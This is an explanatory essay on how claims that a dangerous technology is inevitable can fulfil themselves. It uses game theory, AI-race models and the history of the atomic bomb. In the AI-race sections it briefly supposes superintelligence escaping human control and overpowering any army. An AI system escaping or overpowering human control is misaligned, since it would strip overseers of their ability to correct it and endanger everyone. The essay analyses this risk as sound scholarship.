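# Self-fulfilling claims that a dangerous technology is inevitable

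## What makes a claim of inevitability self-fulfilling

An inevitability claim is a claim that someone will build a technology whatever the speaker or the audience decides. Governments, companies and scientists have made such claims even about technologies they thought could be catastrophic. A recent example comes from William Dally, a senior vice president of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. He told US senators during the 2023–2024 Oversight of AI hearings that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", since AI algorithms "are widely published and available to all". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes the remark as typical of industry witnesses, who often described AI's development as unavoidable. On Dally's account, any country or company that held back would do so alone.

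AI is only the latest technology to be called inevitable. According to the historian Michael Bess in *Planet in Peril* (2022), efforts to rein in fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology (the design of new organisms) and AI have all failed, each met with the same argument that "someone else will beat us to it". The wording is Bess's own composite.

Such a claim can be true. It can also become true because enough people believe it, and afterwards the two cases look much alike.

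### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton named the second case a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he wrote that it begins as "a false definition of the situation" and provokes new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". People now commonly use the term more loosely, for any prediction that comes true at least partly because people believe it and act on it.

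Merton illustrates the self-fulfilling prophecy with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound and has plenty of cash available, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its debts. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue frightens others into joining it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so this one fails by the end of the second day. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that it was true all along, a result Merton called a "reign of error". He noted that predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect the comet. He also describes two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's "defensive" stockpiling of weapons with more of its own, and the expectation helps to produce the war. Game theorists model one version of this as an assurance game, in which each side would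 prefer not to arm if it expected the other not to.

Merton's word "false" fits technologies poorly, because at the time of the prediction there is often no settled fact that could make it false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, prefers "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. In his account, someone believes something, acts on the belief, and the action makes it true. The test is whether the outcome would change if only the belief changed.

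Unlike the looser definition, Biggs's requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the direction of cause and think their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so he doesn't count it. A company's leaders may likewise know that their forecasts attract money and rivals, but Biggs would still count that case as long as their audience thinks the forecasts merely reflect the facts.

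The bank run is a weaker example of a self-fulfilling claim than its fame suggests. In the statistical studies that Biggs reviews, panics led some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed already differed financially from those that survived. Large depositors knew more about a bank's condition, and their confidence could keep a solvent bank from failing. So a rumour can precede a collapse without doing much to cause it. Similarly, a technology may arrive after people have called it inevitable without their claims having done much to bring it about.

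A prophecy can also be self-defeating, failing because people believe it and act to prevent what it predicts. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. The usual modern example is the year 2000 problem, when owners feared that their computers would misread the new date and repaired them in time. A scientist who warns that a terrible weapon is coming may be hoping for this effect. The same forecast could lead one government to seek a ban and another to open a laboratory, so nobody can tell its effect from the wording alone.

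### Two arguments for building

The claim that a dangerous technology is inevitable does not by itself give anyone a reason to help build it. Biggs notices the same missing step in Marxism, which he parodies as "The revolution is inevitable, and so we should foment it!" People who want to build a dangerous technology usually supply that step with one of two arguments.

The replaceability argument holds that refraining is pointless because someone else will do the same thing. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

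- R1. Somebody other than us is able to build the technology.
- R2. If we refrain, they will build it, and about as soon.
- R3. The result will be at least as bad in their hands as in ours.
- R4. Our building it does not make them build it sooner or more recklessly.
- Conclusion: our refraining would prevent no harm, so it is pointless.

Dally's remark supports R1 but supports R2 only weakly, because published algorithms show that others could go on, but not that they would. For a good such as oil, R2 is also a matter of degree. Economists use the term "replacement rate" for the share of one producer's withheld supply that other producers provide instead.

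R3 tends to appear in a stronger form, in which the other builder is worse. Much of the current argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, perhaps by as much as people exceed frogs or fieldmice (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists, among the industry's reasons for continuing, the belief that otherwise "a less scrupulous competitor" will develop AGI. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, both make this kind of argument about authoritarian states such as China, saying that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI first. The paper itself doubts that a race to AGI was under way when it was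 published.

Speakers seldom state R4, the part of the argument where the claim becomes self-fulfilling. If our programme is the reason others have theirs, then we helped create the "someone else" in R2.

The benefits argument holds that a technology's gains are too large for refusal or delay to be acceptable. Its premises are different:

- B1. The technology would bring very large gains.
- B2. Nothing safer would bring comparable gains in comparable time.
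- B3. The gains outweigh the harms, counting the chance of catastrophe.
- B4. Delay would lose more in gains than it would save by making the technology safer.
- Conclusion: refusing or delaying the technology is unacceptable.

The benefits argument would work even for a builder with no rivals. The replaceability argument needs rivals, but it would work even if the builder thought the technology wholly bad. The benefits argument is about what people ought to do, and doesn't by itself predict what they will do. It becomes an inevitability claim, in which B1 plays the same role as R2, once the speaker adds that nobody will give up gains on that scale. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge took this step in a 1993 paper for NASA. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises his view as being that superintelligent machines offered so much that people would stop at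 nothing to have them first.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds a similar link in Altman's 2024 essay on AI, which it says presents AI as the culmination of thousands of years of progress and then as the source of prosperity for everyone, and uses the two claims together to justify the present scale of investment. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that essays by both Altman and Amodei treat AGI's arrival as historically inevitable. The case against Amodei looks weaker. In the sentence at issue, he says that AI "simply offers an opportunity to get us there more quickly", where "there" means the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, so he is forecasting politics more than who will build what. Close reading of this kind can also show only how an essay tries to persuade, not whether it persuaded anyone who could invest or vote.

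### Determinism as theory and as justification

Sometimes the speaker supports R2 with a view of history instead of pointing to any rival. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* cites a blunt version, Gabor's Law, by which everything technologically possible ends up happening. Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong belief in AI's transforming power, that the transformation is inevitable, from a weak one, that it is only likely. They place Altman in the strong camp because he has called the coming future "unstoppable". The philosopher Nick Bostrom belongs in the weak camp because he makes the outcome conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible.

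Scholars of science and technology have mostly given up on determinism, and Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that the field has "conclusively rejected" it. Some still defend a restricted version, arguing that people have little choice over technology's course in the long run, or wherever armies and firms must adopt what works or lose to those that do. They can point to inventions that several people made independently at about the same time.

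The academic verdict on technological determinism matters less than it might seem to, because people can go on using the idea every day to justify what they are doing even if scholars refute it as a theory of how technology and history develop. Sally Wyatt made this distinction between theory and justification in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008). She disliked determinism because it "leaves no space for human choice or intervention", but she also thought it "no longer sufficient to dismiss it for its conceptual crudeness". STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019) reproduces both passages.

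Leonardi and Jackson (2004) found that leaders of high-tech companies going through reorganisation told the public that technology made certain changes inevitable, and so avoided responsibility for their own decisions. Eisikovits (2024) points out in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* that AI companies have an obvious interest in similar talk because they make their money from the technology's adoption. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, goes further and argues that a few powerful organisations create most catastrophic risk.

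Neither a speaker's stake in a claim of inevitability nor their sincerity settles whether it is true. Eisikovits himself grants that the argument has real force in national security, where rivals are already developing autonomous weapons. His counter-example is the smartphone, which seemed a fact of life until American school districts began banning it from schools. But the bans restricted where people could use phones and did not stop their production. People often confuse these two kinds of control, and a society may have a good deal of choice over how it uses a technology but very little over whether the technology exists.

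### A three-part test

An inevitability claim is self-fulfilling if it meets three conditions:

1. The outcome was not already settled when people made the claim.
2. People whose decisions mattered believed it.
3. Their belief made the technology likelier, or brought it earlier.

A claim of inevitability is self-fulfilling only if the outcome was still open, the people who believed the claim could influence the outcome, and they acted as they did because they believed it. Enthusiasts for this kind of explanation tend to overlook the third condition. A government may sincerely believe that its rivals are building a weapon but want the weapon for prestige anyway, in which case correcting the belief would change nothing. Biggs raises this doubt about Merton's main application, racial discrimination in schooling. White Americans said that they denied black children a proper education because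 they thought them less able, but Biggs suspects that this belief was largely a rationalisation of hatred and fear.

The Senate hearings show the usual limits of the evidence. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* interprets this as a direct effect of inevitability talk on a legislator. The remark is decent evidence for the second condition, since Blumenthal was in a position to act, but thin evidence for the third. He may have been judging whether a pause had enough votes, and nothing in the remark shows that he would have backed one if he had thought it possible.

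The third condition comes down to a subtraction:

Effect of the belief = (chance that someone builds the technology by a given date if people believe the claim) − (chance that someone builds it by that date if they do not)

A claim of inevitability helps to fulfil itself if believing it raises the chance that the technology arrives by a given date, and tends to defeat itself if believing it lowers that chance. The belief makes little or no difference if the technology was coming anyway or was never going to work. The date matters because a belief that brings a weapon forward by ten years greatly raises the chance of seeing it soon but may not change the chance of seeing it within a century.

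Take two countries, A and B, and a weapon that either could build within twenty years. Suppose that A builds it with a chance of 90% if it believes that B will build it anyway, and 30% if it doesn't. B makes its own decision without regard to A. (Real rivals watch each other, so this is a simplification.) The chance that at least one of them builds the weapon then depends on how determined B really is:

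| Chance that B builds | Someone builds, if A believes the claim | Someone builds, if A does not | Effect of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| 40% | 94% | 58% | 36 points |
| 95% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 3 points |

In the middle row, the chance that neither country builds is 10% × 60% = 6% if A believes the claim, and 70% × 60% = 42% if it does not. A's belief always lowers this chance by 60 points multiplied by the chance that B stays out. An equally strong belief in A therefore does little harm when the claim is true, because B would build anyway, but is decisive when the claim is false. Out of a hundred histories in the middle row in which A believes the claim, ninety-four end with the weapon, and fifty-eight would have ended with it regardless. A historian who blamed the belief for any one of the ninety-four would be wrong more often than right, even though the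 belief raised the chance of the weapon by 36 points.

For real technologies, nobody can fill in the third column, because history ran only once, and people held the belief. Comparing technologies that people called inevitable with those they didn't helps little, since people tend to call a technology inevitable when it already looks feasible. Expert forecasts don't supply the missing number either, because they estimate when AGI will arrive in the actual world, where many decision-makers already expect it. Fisher and Severini also worry about who answers the expert surveys. About 68% of respondents to the surveys Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run.

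Researchers do find effects when they can plant a belief at random. Biggs reports an experiment in which researchers told teachers at the start of a school year that certain pupils, chosen at random, had special promise. Of those pupils, 63% went on to score above the median of the others on an IQ test, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In another experiment, researchers reversed the popularity figures shown to visitors to a music website. Downloads shifted sharply towards the worst songs, but the very best songs slowly recovered, which suggests that both belief and merit affected downloads.

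Researchers cannot randomly assign beliefs to governments, so Biggs turns to natural experiments, cases in which we know in hindsight that the belief was false at the time. For a dangerous technology, that means finding out what the supposed rivals were doing when the builder invoked them. Evidence that they had no program would show that the builder had overestimated the chance of a rival. It would not tell us how likely they would have been to build the technology if the builder had held back, since they might have started later for their own reasons.

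## How expecting a rival to build can make both sides build

In the example of countries A and B, B decided whether to build without considering what A was doing. When each country watches the other, a government that builds because it expects its rival to build also gives that rival a reason to build.

Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. Merton's two stockpiling nations are an example. Even if neither wants a war, neither can be sure what the other's weapons are for, and both end up with more to fear. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. AI may be a bad case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites analysts who fear that AI could favour attackers,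 for instance by helping them invent biological weapons, and adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

How much the expectation matters depends on what each state would do if it knew that the other was holding back.

### Two games with different answers

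In the prisoner's dilemma, two captured partners in crime each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published by the American research institute RAND, traces the dilemma to work done there in the 1950s. People who want to race to AGI often assume that countries are in the prisoners' position. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this assumption and finds that the replaceability argument also rests on it.

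In an assurance game, by contrast, each side really would stop if it expected the other to. Suppose that a country faces these payoffs, and that its rival faces the same ones:

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country refrains | 10 | 0 |
| Country builds | 7 | 3 |

If both refrain, neither gains by switching alone (10 beats 7). The same is true if both build (3 beats 0). Either outcome can therefore last, and which one the countries reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let q be the chance, in the country's own estimation, that its rival will build:

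- Expected payoff from refraining = 10(1 − q) + 0q = 10 − 10q
- Expected payoff from building = 7(1 − q) + 3q = 7 − 4q

Building is better when 7 − 4q is greater than 10 − 10q, which is true when q is greater than one half.

A country that puts q, the probability that its rival will build, at 0.4 expects a payoff of 6 from refraining and 5.4 from building, so it refrains. Suppose an intelligence chief, or a company that wants a contract, then convinces the country's leaders that the rival's programme is unstoppable, and q rises to 0.6. The expected payoff is now 4 from refraining and 4.6 from building, so the country builds, although the rival's programme hasn't changed. If the rival notices, and its own estimate that the country will build rises above one half, it builds too and the claim comes true. Raising q by the same amount from 0.1 to 0.3 would not have changed the country's decision,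 because q would still have been below one half.

The threshold depends on how much better it is to refrain together than to build alone (10 − 7 = 3) and how much better it is to build than to refrain when the rival is building (3 − 0 = 3). It equals the first difference divided by the sum of the two, or 3/6. The more a country has to gain from building alone, the less suspicion it takes to make it build.

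If the payoff for building alone is 12 instead of 7, building is worth 12 − 9q and refraining is still worth 10 − 10q, so building is better by 2 + q, whatever q is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a claim about the rival cannot change the decision, because the country would build even if it were certain that the rival had stopped. Its leaders may still talk about the rival constantly, since that is a more respectable reason than wanting to be on top. The claim could also make them build faster.

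### Tipping and provocation

In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström dropped the assumption that each country knows the other's payoffs. Their two players decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, and neither knows how keen the other is to arm. Each would almost certainly like it best if neither armed. But there is a small chance that a player will arm whatever the other does, and under some conditions this is enough to make an arms race the only equilibrium.

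In a simplified version, there are ten equally likely types of government. The first type always builds. The second builds if it thinks the chance of the other side building is above 5%, the third if it thinks the chance is above 15%, and so on in steps of ten points up to 85% for the tenth. Since one type in ten always builds, the second type faces a chance of at least 10% and builds as well. The third type can work out that the first two will build, so it faces a chance of at least 20% and builds too. The same reasoning applies to each later type in turn, until all ten build. Two governments of the tenth type would both have been happy to refrain, but they end up in a race because neither knows that the other is also of the tenth type.

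The cascade continues only if, at every step, the types already building are numerous enough to tip the next one. If the third type held out until 25%, the process could stop at 20%, with eight types out of ten refraining. Communication can also stop it. Baliga and Sjöström found that if types that build regardless are rare enough, and the two sides can exchange messages before they decide, there is an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. An inevitability claim works in the opposite direction, because it assigns the rival to the first type, which builds whatever happens.

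*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), by the same two economists, adds an outsider who knows something about one side's inclinations and can freely make a public statement. The statement's effect depends on how the two sides react to each other. If aggression by one makes the other more aggressive, as in an assurance game, a hawkish outsider can provoke both at once, since each expects the other to have heard the statement. A dovish outsider has no influence in this case. If aggression by one makes the other more inclined to give way, as in the game of chicken, a hawkish outsider has no influence, but a dovish one can make a clash less likely by getting one side to back down, though the other then becomes bolder.

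An arms manufacturer or an AI company that talks up a foreign programme could be acting like the hawk, but only if it knows something its listeners don't. Rational listeners would ignore a commentator who was only guessing, though real governments may be easier to provoke.

### Why a close race is worse when everyone knows it is close

A belief about rivals can also make a technology more dangerous without making it any more likely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), using a model in which every team is already building AI and chooses only its level of safety, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losing team gets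 an amount between 0 and 1 that depends on how hostile the teams are. At full hostility, losing is as bad as a disaster.

In the abstract model, more teams and more hostility can raise the danger, and so, surprisingly, can more information. To see how information can do this, suppose there are two fully hostile teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, because otherwise the other team could drop its precautions and overtake it. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to two thirds. A leader that knew it was far ahead could be very careful, but the gap between two random capabilities is seldom that large.

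In race narratives, the rival is usually close behind. Believing this leads a team in this model to give up its precautions, whether or not the belief is correct. However, we cannot use the model to judge whether a race is inevitable, because none of its teams can choose to stay out.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. They grant that superintelligence would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. These are premises of the case for racing, but Katzke and Futerman argue that both count against it. If superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, China or Russia might attack American data centres before the work was finished.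 If the system escaped control, it would by assumption be stronger than any army. If it stayed under control, the few people running it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which could end American democracy. Secrecy would not help, because rivals would keep pace if their spies stole the research and would have more reason to attack if their spies failed.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that neither built, which makes this an assurance game (they call it a trust dilemma). Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both refrain, 2 for building alone, 0 for refraining alone and 1 each if both build. With those numbers, a state should build only if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above 8/9, or about 89%.

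Another example in the paper gives a much lower threshold. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, and would do so unless it put the chance of a Chinese system below 10%. Neither set of numbers is an estimate, and the example leaves out the risk of war, which would raise the threshold. The difference still matters for any treaty, because under the first set of numbers Washington would hold back from building if it thought it only a little more than 11% likely that China was complying, while under the second it would have to be more than 90% sure.

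The argument also depends on the assumption that states seek survival, which Katzke and Futerman do not defend. A government that wanted supremacy would value building alone more highly, and if it valued that enough, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. A ruling party might want supremacy even if most of its citizens would rather have safety. People who accept the paper's premises will find it hard to defend racing, but the paper cannot show that any actual government shares those premises.

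*Against racing to AGI* starts with the prisoner's dilemma that its opponents assume and moves in stages to an assurance game. The last column below applies the threshold formula to the paper's payoffs, which are meant only as rankings.

| Stage of the argument | Both refrain | Race alone | Refrain alone | Both race | Racing pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Pays at any q |
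| A race raises catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Pays at any q |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings gains of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

The paper's case for the second row is partly about safety research. It argues that tests revealing a dangerous system are of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping, and that faster progress leaves less time to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. For the third row, it argues that a lead may not last, because AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and followers can catch up more cheaply than leaders can advance.

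These two stages achieve less than the paper suggests. In the third row, racing still never does worse than refraining, and it does better if there is any chance that the rival will race, although the paper says racing is no longer the dominant strategy there. The game changes only in the last row, where the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because states could share safety research, agree on rules and perhaps deter cheats. A defender of racing will answer that the dispute is about whether states can do these things.

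The paper makes a stronger argument about how racing affects the rival. It argues that no country is certain to race, but that one that starts may convince its rival that it has to race too, "potentially making AGI Racing a self-fulfilling prophecy". This challenges R4, the premise that our building doesn't make the other side build sooner. The paper takes no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what. Refraining could be right even then, because human extinction might be worse than domination by a rival.

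Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the game depend on how bad a loss of control would be. In their model, two states either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause, with none. They measure the cost of a catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest where luck plays a small part, their formulas give these results:

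- Below about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race whatever they expect of each other.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that the advantage of winning over losing is only 70% as large, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If one state is well ahead, the leader might instead pause, and the laggard might use the opportunity to keep racing. In that case, reassuring the leader about the laggard's intentions would be a mistake.

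In the model's formulas, one of the two states that "pause" still gets superintelligence, safely. The model therefore compares careful building with reckless building and leaves out the option of not building superintelligence at all. The paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review. Two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A third, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, so these three papers aren't independent sources.

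RAND's own modelling does not all support the other side. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* bridges both readings, despite its title, and takes account of the returns that states earn along the way, their beliefs about costs, and when they think AGI will arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the AGI race to include existential and systemic risks that accumulate, and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. The dispute is mainly over which numbers to put in the payoff table, not the mathematics, and those numbers depend on how likely a loss of control is and how much a winner would gain.

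### How to tell which game it is

In both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so a leader who says he wishes nobody were building the technology may be sincere in either. The games differ in how a country behaves once it believes its rival has stopped. Continuing to build, as the United States did with its missiles after the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union proved imaginary, suggests that the rival was not the deciding reason. Slowing down suggests an assurance game. So does offering to open one's own laboratories to inspection, because such an offer commits a country to more than a speech does, and a country that meant to cheat would be unlikely to make it.

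Decision-makers act on the payoffs they believe they face. Scientists may be right that losing control would be a disaster, but a president who thinks the danger is science fiction will still play a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more worried, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence is thin, because the order required companies to share test results, not to give up a lead, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Evidence on China's aims bears mainly on q, and would not change the mind of an American government that wanted supremacy.

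### What inspection can change

In an assurance game, inspection works by lowering q, each side's estimate of the chance that its rival is building. With the payoffs of 10, 7, 3 and 0, inspectors only need to bring q below one half on both sides, so they don't have to prove that the rival is refraining.

In the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 12 for building alone, better information about the rival achieves nothing by itself. But inspection may also give the other side time to respond. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and the rival then builds too, leaving the cheat with 3 instead of 12. The expected payoff from cheating is then 12 − 9d, which is less than the 10 from mutual restraint if d is above 2/9, or about 22%. Sanctions could also deter cheating. If they took 5 points from a lone builder, they would reduce the 12 back to 7 and restore the assurance game. *Against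 racing to AGI* admits that there are few concrete proposals for penalties that are strong enough, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival.

The calculation for d assumes that the rival can respond in time. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that superintelligence would arrive as a sudden leap and bring immediate dominance, since a state that discovered the cheating after the leap could not respond. Inspectors would have to catch the project early. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because with current methods the project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see.

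Katzke and Futerman also discuss why arms control is rare even though arms races waste money. They adopt Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation that monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. This trade-off is worst for technologies that, like AI in general, are used throughout an economy and have military and civilian uses that look alike. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would stand apart from most civilian AI. But the companies that say they are aiming at superintelligence also sell their models to the public, so an inspector might struggle to separate the superintelligence project from the commercial one. Developers may also need less hardware as algorithms improve, leaving less for satellites to detect.

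Inspection carries a further risk if an agreement breaks down. Inspectors who establish that a rival has stopped may also learn how far it had got, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, two evenly matched teams become careless when they know each other's progress.

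## Nuclear weapons: what builders said about rivals and what rivals were doing

Archives and memoirs now show both what American officials believed about their nuclear rivals and what those rivals were doing. The two can be compared for three well-documented decisions: the atomic bomb project of 1939 to 1945, the choice to develop a hydrogen bomb in 1950, and the missile build-up after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957. Each time, the people who wanted to build pointed to a competitor. Their claims about the competitor varied in accuracy, and whether they were right did not always matter.

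### The fear of a German bomb

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. By the next summer, refugee physicists in the United States feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a warning to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. As evidence, Einstein noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of von Weizsäcker, a senior German official, was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American work on uranium. The suspicion was reasonable, since the German army did start a uranium project that year.

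In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, also refugees, calculated in 1940 that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235. They said they had no information that anyone else had thought of this, but because all the data were published, they found it "quite conceivable" that Germany was already developing a bomb. They advised building one as a counter-threat because no shelter would protect people from it. The published data, like the published algorithms that Dally cited, are better evidence for R1 (others can build it) than for R2 (others will).

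According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), the memorandum led directly to a government committee, whose report in the summer of 1941 led to an official British project. Winston Churchill approved it, remarking that he was content with existing explosives but "we must not stand in the path of improvement". This sounds more like technological determinism than fear of Hitler, though Britain was already at war with Germany and Churchill had little need to mention it. The British report also persuaded Washington, which had moved slowly since Einstein's letter.

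Germany and the United States then made opposite decisions within a year. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that no bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, and handed the work to a civilian research council. In June Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer recalled that the physicists promised nothing for three or four years and asked for so little money that he stopped counting on a bomb. Germany kept a small reactor programme, but it had not produced a self-sustaining chain reaction by the end of the war. By the end of 1942 Roosevelt had approved the factories of the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

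Heisenberg later encouraged the idea that he had deliberately held back from building a German bomb. The historian Mark Walker, who studied the German records, instead argues that officials decided against an industrial effort because they expected the war to end before it could produce a weapon. On either account, the Manhattan Project had no serious competitor for almost all of its duration.

Nobody in Washington could be sure at the time how far Germany had got. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof. He sent a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind the Allied armies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the German official's son whom Einstein had mentioned in his 1939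 letter to Roosevelt. The papers convinced Goudsmit that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. By his later account, he told an American officer that the United States would now not need to use its own bomb, and the officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, writes that the Americans accelerated the project after December 1944 so that they could use the bombs before the war ended. He adds that planners had ruled out Germany as a target in May 1943, and that Groves wrote in April 1945 that the target had "always" been Japan. The acceleration is stronger evidence than the choice of target that the Americans were no longer racing Germany. A government could want a bomb to deter Hitler without planning to drop it on Germany, but it could not speed up in order to beat a rival that it knew was not building one.

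Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, resigned in December 1944, after it became clear that Germany had no viable bomb programme. He was the only scientist who quit, according to CNDP, an Indian coalition for nuclear disarmament, and nobody quit when Germany surrendered. Richard Feynman, another physicist at Los Alamos, told the BBC in 1981 that he had "immorally" failed to reconsider: "I simply didn't think, okay?" In a 1985 essay, Rotblat described the reasons his colleagues gave him for staying. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan and to argue about the bomb's future afterwards, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

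The claim about Germany therefore passes the three-part test for the start of the project but fails it for the end. In 1941 the outcome was still open, and fear of a German bomb influenced the people who could decide whether to build one. By 1945 they had learned that the fear was mistaken, but this did not change what they did. Physicists in several countries had seen that a bomb might be possible, so someone would probably have built one eventually. But it is hard to imagine a government spending $2 billion on an unproven weapon without an emergency. The fear of Germany probably brought the bomb forward by several years, so that it was ready during a war in which both sides were already burning cities. The physicists of 1939 to 1941 had fair grounds for this fear, even though it turned out to be false, so it is harsh to call it "unfounded", as an essay in the New Statesman (2026) does.

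The forecast of a German bomb also never came true. The Manhattan Project was secret, so it could not push Germany into trying harder, and the two-sided escalation described in the threshold model never began. The British were holding Heisenberg and several colleagues when news of Hiroshima came, and the physicists at first refused to believe it. The Soviet government knew more about the project than the Germans did.

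### The Franck Report and the Soviet bomb

In the summer of 1945, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a last attempt to prevent the bomb's use (The Nation, 2025). In June, a committee led by the physicist James Franck that included Szilard warned the Secretary of War that, without an effective international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the United States first showed the world that it had the weapon. The committee predicted that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. Secrecy would not help, it argued, because Soviet physicists knew enough to retrace the work. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, because it believed a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed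 for an agreement.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The forecast by Franck's committee was very good, but the committee had wanted it to help prevent the outcome it described. Whether the committee's proposal could have done that depends on how Stalin would have responded.

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) traces the origins of the Soviet programme. Soviet spies reported on the British project in 1941. In spring 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that this meant the work was being done in secret. Stalin approved a small programme. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria in charge of a crash effort. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos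 who spied for Moscow, had passed on the design that Soviet scientists copied for their first test. Holloway thought that without espionage they would have succeeded in 1951 or 1952.

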